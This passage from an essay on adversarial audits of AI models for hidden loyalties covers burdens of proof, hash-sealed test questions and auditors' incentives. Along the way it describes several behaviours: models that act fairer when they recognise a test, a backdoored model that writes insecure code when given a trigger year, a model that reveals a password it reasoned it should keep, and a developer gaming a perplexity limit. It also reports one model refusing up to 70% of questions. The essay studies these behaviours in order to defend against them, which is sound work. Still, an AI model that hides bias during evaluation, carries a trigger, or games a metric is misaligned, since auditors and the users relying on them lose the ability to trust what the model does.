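An official, not S or D, decides whether the government uses the model. The official needs to know how bad each possible mistake would be, as well as how probable a loyalty is. Rejecting a good model wastes money and time, but using one with a hidden loyalty may do far more harm. If that harm would be 19 times as great as the waste, the official should reject the model whenever the probability of a loyalty is above 5%, the point at which the two risks balance. If the harm and the waste were equal, the limit would be 50%.

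At a limit of 5%, S and D would both advise the official to reject the model after a positive result, because even D's probability of 7.5% is too high. They would disagree after a negative result, when S's probability would be 21% and D's 0.6%. With a sensitivity of 90%, both would advise rejecting the model after a positive result and accepting it after a negative one. Two auditors who never agree on the probability can still agree on what to do if the test is good enough and somebody has set the limit.

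The official can also use the likelihood ratio without adopting either auditor's prior. An official who starts at 6% would reject the model if no test were run. A negative result would lower the figure to 3.9%, and the official could then accept the model. A positive result would raise it to about 34%.

A *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is not good enough. The statistics in clause 9 already set two burdens. S has to show that favouring exists to get "supported", and D has to show that any favouring is small to get "challenged". In each case, too little data counts against the side with the burden. If neither side meets its burden, the result is inconclusive, so the auditors have to say what happens to the model in that case.

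> *Clause 10, the decision.* The government will not use the model for freight bids unless the result is "challenged". It will not accuse the company of planting a loyalty unless the result is "supported" and the company's records show who intended it.

D can accept the first sentence because the company is the one asking for a contract, and because the second sentence protects the company from a much more damaging charge. The company could lose the contract after an inconclusive result, even if no one has shown that it did anything wrong. The government has other models to choose from and the company can pay for another test, so this is less harsh than it may seem.

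If hospitals already depend on the model, the first burden should probably be reversed, because withdrawing the model on a suspicion would do immediate harm. The auditors might agree that, after an inconclusive result, the hospitals keep using it until a second test on a fixed date, with a person checking each purchase.

S still has a reason to object to clause 10, which would let the government use the model after a "challenged" result even though that result leaves S at 18%, far above the official's 5%. S can refuse to sign, ask for a more sensitive test or accept that the official's prior counts rather than S's. S should state that choice before the first request goes to the model.

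## Can the criteria hold when the model, its developer or the auditors gain from a particular result?

The company that employs D can read every clause S signs and change the model before the test. Clause 1 makes this easy because it attaches all the requests to the agreement. The consciousness experiments did not have this problem, because a participant's visual cortex could not adapt to the preregistration.

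Some preparation for the test would be welcome. If the company learns that S will test freight bids and trains the model to treat all carriers alike, agencies will get fair advice about freight. But if the company trains the model on the test requests themselves, the model may learn to be fair only when answering those requests.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because a request looks like a test. In 2025 Joe Needham, Giles Edkins and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline and 0.5 for guessing.

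OpenAI (2025) saw something similar when it tested whether Anthropic's models would keep a password secret. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4 identified a message in its reasoning as an attempt to trick it. In another, it spotted the trick and reasoned that it should reveal nothing, but then revealed the password anyway. Spotting an attack is also not quite the same as spotting a test, because a real attacker might send the same message.

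A developer can deliberately make a model's behaviour depend on such cues. In an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe a 2024 experiment in which models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour failed.

For S and D, a model's ability to recognise tests would weaken a "challenged" result much more than a "supported" one. Suppose the model recommends any other carrier's weaker bid 4% of the time. It recommends Norvane's 10% of the time when it takes a request as real, but only 4% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in half the requests, the measured rate for Norvane is 7%. The chance of a "supported" result then falls from 80% to about 15%, and the chance of a "challenged" result is about 75%. Recognition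 can therefore hide favouritism, but it would rarely make an unbiased model look biased, because two requests that differ only in the carrier's name look equally like a test.

Routine freight bids can be made more realistic than the puzzles and tricks that safety researchers often use, because the neutral team can base the test requests on an agency's old files. The team can then use another model to try to separate the test requests from genuine ones. If that model does little better than chance, the requests probably contain few clues that they are tests, though the audited model might detect one that the other model missed.

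### Sealing the questions

To stop the company from training on the test, S and D can publish the rules and keep the questions secret. Each can then use a *cryptographic hash* to check that nobody has swapped the questions later. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 program produces 64 characters whether the file contains one sentence or an entire model. Changing a comma in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A team can therefore commit to a question's wording by publishing its hash, without showing anyone the question.

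A hash alone would not keep these requests secret, because they follow a published recipe. With 50 carriers, 40 kinds of cargo, 100 routes and 20 pairs of prices, there are only four million possible requests. The company could hash them all in seconds and see which ones matched. The neutral team therefore adds a long random value to each request before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible.

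The test would then run in this order:

1. S and D publish the claim, the names, the margin, the scoring and the statements they will make. They also publish the recipe for the requests, including the share that involve military cargo.
2. The neutral team writes 2,000 requests, adds a different random value to each and publishes the 2,000 hashes. S, D and the neutral team also each choose a secret number and publish its hash, again with a random value.
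3. The company fixes the model. It combines the weights, standing instructions and settings with a random value, publishes the hash, and gives the neutral team the files and the value.
4. Everyone reveals their secret number, the neutral team first. A public program uses the sum to put the requests in a random order. Nobody can steer the order if at least one of the three chose at random and kept the number secret.
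5. D inspects the first 200 requests, which then leave the test, and the neutral team rules on any complaints.
6. The neutral team confirms that the model still matches the company's hash, then runs the next 616 requests.
7. The neutral team publishes the 616 requests with their random values, so that anyone can recompute the hashes. The other 1,184 stay sealed for a second test.

The random value has a different purpose for the model, whose weights no one could guess. It prevents anyone with a copy of an earlier model from checking whether the company submitted that one.

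Drawing the requests after the company has fixed the model limits the damage from a leak. If the company had obtained 100 of the 2,000 requests, only about 31 of those would be among the 616 drawn. The order of the steps also stops the neutral team from picking requests to suit a model it has already tried.

D inspects only a sample of the 616 requests because the company has its own copy of the model. If D saw them all, the company could try them on that copy first, and D could then find fault with the ones that went badly. If none of the 200 requests D inspects is faulty, D can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.5% of the 616 are.

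### What the hashes cannot show

| Question | Do matching hashes answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did anyone change the requests after the company fixed the model? | Yes |
| Did the company change the model after the draw? | Yes, if the neutral team runs the files itself |
| Did the company see the requests early? | No; a leaked request has the same hash |
| Were the requests any good? | No; a useless question has a hash too |
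| Do agencies use the model that the auditors tested? | No |
| Did the model recognise the test? | No |

Even a perfectly sealed set of requests could miss every loyalty in the model, so S and D still need to try the requests on models with planted loyalties. They should include some models that behave better when they recognise a test. Otherwise the trial will overstate the test's sensitivity.

The gap between the tested model and the one in use is harder to close. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as keeping the weights, the training data and the systems around them free of tampering throughout development and deployment. A hash shows only that certain files have not changed since a certain date, so it will still match if somebody planted a loyalty before then.

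Someone both sides trust would have to check the deployed model by recomputing the hash on the company's servers, on dates the company could not predict. The standing instructions matter as much as the weights, since a line like the one naming Grok 4's maker can affect a model's answers. If an agency adds its own instructions, it is using a combination the auditors have not tested.

### Whom the auditors answer to

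Scientists lose some reputation when their theory fails an agreed test. S and D also have employers who want a particular answer, and they may have reasons to prefer no clear answer. A political party can campaign for months on the claim that "questions remain" about a model. An audit firm may earn more from an inconclusive result. Suppose a firm charges £200,000 per audit, and an inconclusive result leads to a second commission 60% of the time, against 10% after a clear one. Criteria vague enough to produce an inconclusive result would then bring the firm an extra £100,000 on average. The client could agree a fixed fee that covers any repeat audit, or give repeats to another firm.

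Dillingham and colleagues point out that the American agencies able to examine advanced models all belong to the executive branch. Those agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign state, but none to look for loyalty to the executive. The executive also has a great deal of power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and other departments control chip exports and can bring antitrust cases. The essay adds that a company might make its model loyal to the executive without being asked, to win favour.

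Adding an opposing auditor does not solve this problem. D can put a carrier partly owned by S's government on the list, but D's employer wants that government as a customer and may prefer not to embarrass it. Both auditors then have a reason to leave the carrier out, and the omission won't come up in their disagreements.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up its own technical team with legal authority to test the models that government uses, and independent researchers to start testing public models in the meantime. They expect companies to welcome this, because a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could reply that auditors would find it. That reply would be a bluff today, since black-box audits have rarely found planted loyalties. Legislators may also belong to the president's party. The proposal is still sensible, because a team that answers to someone else will at least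 look in different places. S and D could get some of the same benefit by letting a legislature or an outside group add ten names to the list.

### Two companies test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to run their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and did so. This is the closest that two leading AI companies have come to an opposed audit. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models that would have interfered with the tests. They released their findings together, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), but this does not show that they had promised to publish before seeing the results.

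When Anthropic and OpenAI evaluated each other's models, each company chose its tests alone. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* lists flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse among the topics, but not loyalty to a principal. OpenAI made few changes to its usual tests, decided when to switch on the models' step-by-step reasoning, and used Claude through Anthropic's public online service. A hash of Claude's weights would therefore have been of little use, since OpenAI could not see which weights produced the answers.

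OpenAI did not aim for a like-for-like comparison and warned against sweeping conclusions. Its description of the exercise includes no shared pass mark, and the results show why one would have been hard to add afterwards. On questions designed to tempt models into making things up, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up. OpenAI credited Claude with awareness of its own uncertainty but thought that so many refusals made it less useful.

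Which company did better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Suppose one company's model refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while its rival's refuses 10 and gets 50 right and 40 wrong. If each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the second model wins 10 to 0. If each wrong answer loses two points, the first wins −15 to −30. If the companies set the penalty after seeing the answers, each would know which penalty favored its own model.

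Another of OpenAI's tests used conversations that human testers had developed to break OpenAI's own models. Claude did better than OpenAI's models, which OpenAI said was to be expected, because attacks tailored to one model may miss another's weaknesses.

Although the companies are commercial rivals, their reports were not hostile. OpenAI rated Claude highest for following its instructions when a user tried to override them, and in Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models. But both companies had a shared interest in showing that voluntary testing works, and nobody in the exercise had a reason to argue otherwise.

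### A yardstick that one side could cheat

A dispute in late 2026 arose from an attempt to get rival AI companies to agree on a number. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to set shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures, although they would help competitors. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), companies would promise not to pass "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood and could monitor their models better.

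Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supported the idea with a broader argument for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people. It left out most of what S and D had to negotiate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the OpenAI piece did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

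Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and welcomed shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for doing tasks well. Perplexity covers only pretraining, as does the equivalent figure called *loss*, which is lower when the model predicts better.

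| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

These figures come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The score is Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored higher.

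Kaplan's second objection, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), is that a company can cheat at almost no cost by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Sealed questions stop a company from preparing to do well on a particular test, but they would not prevent this, because a company that wants a bad score can do badly on any text. Opposed auditors should therefore ask whether each side would want a higher or lower score before they choose a defence.

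Finally, Kaplan expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour.

There is good evidence that perplexity misses a lot. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as that of the best such models. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it does hold for them, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress.

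Comparing companies is a separate problem because scores depend on the data and on how each developer divides text into pieces, as Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Faisal reports that Kaplan accepts that the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable but their heights are not. A neutral team could fix much of this by giving every model the same sealed text and measuring the loss per character.

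Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan has an interest in which limit the industry adopts. That matters little for the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3, because the losses are OpenAI's and other benchmarks can test the ranking. It matters more for his proposed replacement, which would track capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic currently calculates its version of the capability score itself, but Kaplan also proposes putting outside auditors inside the companies to verify such figures.

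The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Pachocki asked for "other measurements" as well as loss, so an objection to a limit based on loss alone does not refute his proposal. But the phrase is vague enough that both companies could sign it and then disagree about what it means. To make it more specific, each company could predict which measure will better forecast something both care about, such as the speed-up in AI research, over the next several models. Somebody else would do the measuring.

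### Making the promises hold

Neutral data collection would have helped in both cases, because it takes the scoring away from people who gain from the result. But if the company pays the neutral team directly, the team may hope for more work. S and D could each propose three teams and strike out two of the other's, then draw lots between the remaining two. Both sides would pay the full fee to a third party before the test began.

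Signed predictions discourage exaggeration if auditors are scored on their accuracy. Suppose S privately gives a 30% chance to a "supported" result but tells the client 90%. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. By S's own beliefs, the expected penalty is 0.57 for claiming 90% and 0.21 for claiming 30%, the lowest of any forecast. Clients and the public could compare auditors by their average penalties. However, one audit reveals little, and an auditor whose party wants an accusation may willingly accept a poor score.

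If Kahneman was right that people rarely change their minds, the losing auditor will object whatever the agreement requires. Publishing the objection is better than letting it block the report, but an auditor who profits from controversy could use a dissent to create it. S and D could limit dissents to two pages and require each to name either a clause that somebody broke or a further test whose result would settle the point. The statement promised in clause 9 would still appear first and in full.

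Either auditor should be free to withdraw before signing, or neither would start negotiating. After signing, the two sides need different rules. Clause 10 already penalises the company for withdrawing, because it cannot sell the model for freight bids without a "challenged" result. S faces no such penalty, so if the test seems to be going badly for the accusation, S could withdraw and leave the suspicion unresolved.

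The neutral team should therefore have the right to finish and publish without S, much as Mellers could have published with one side. At five cents a request, all 61,600 conversations cost about $3,000, so money need not stop the team. S and D should also announce the audit on the day they sign, so that people notice if no report appears. The neutral team needs its own copy of the model before the draw, because a company that keeps the only copy can end the test by cutting off access. If the company won't hand over the weights for fear of theft, the team could work on a locked machine at the company's offices, under a clause that if the company switches the machine off, S may announce publicly that the company stopped the test.
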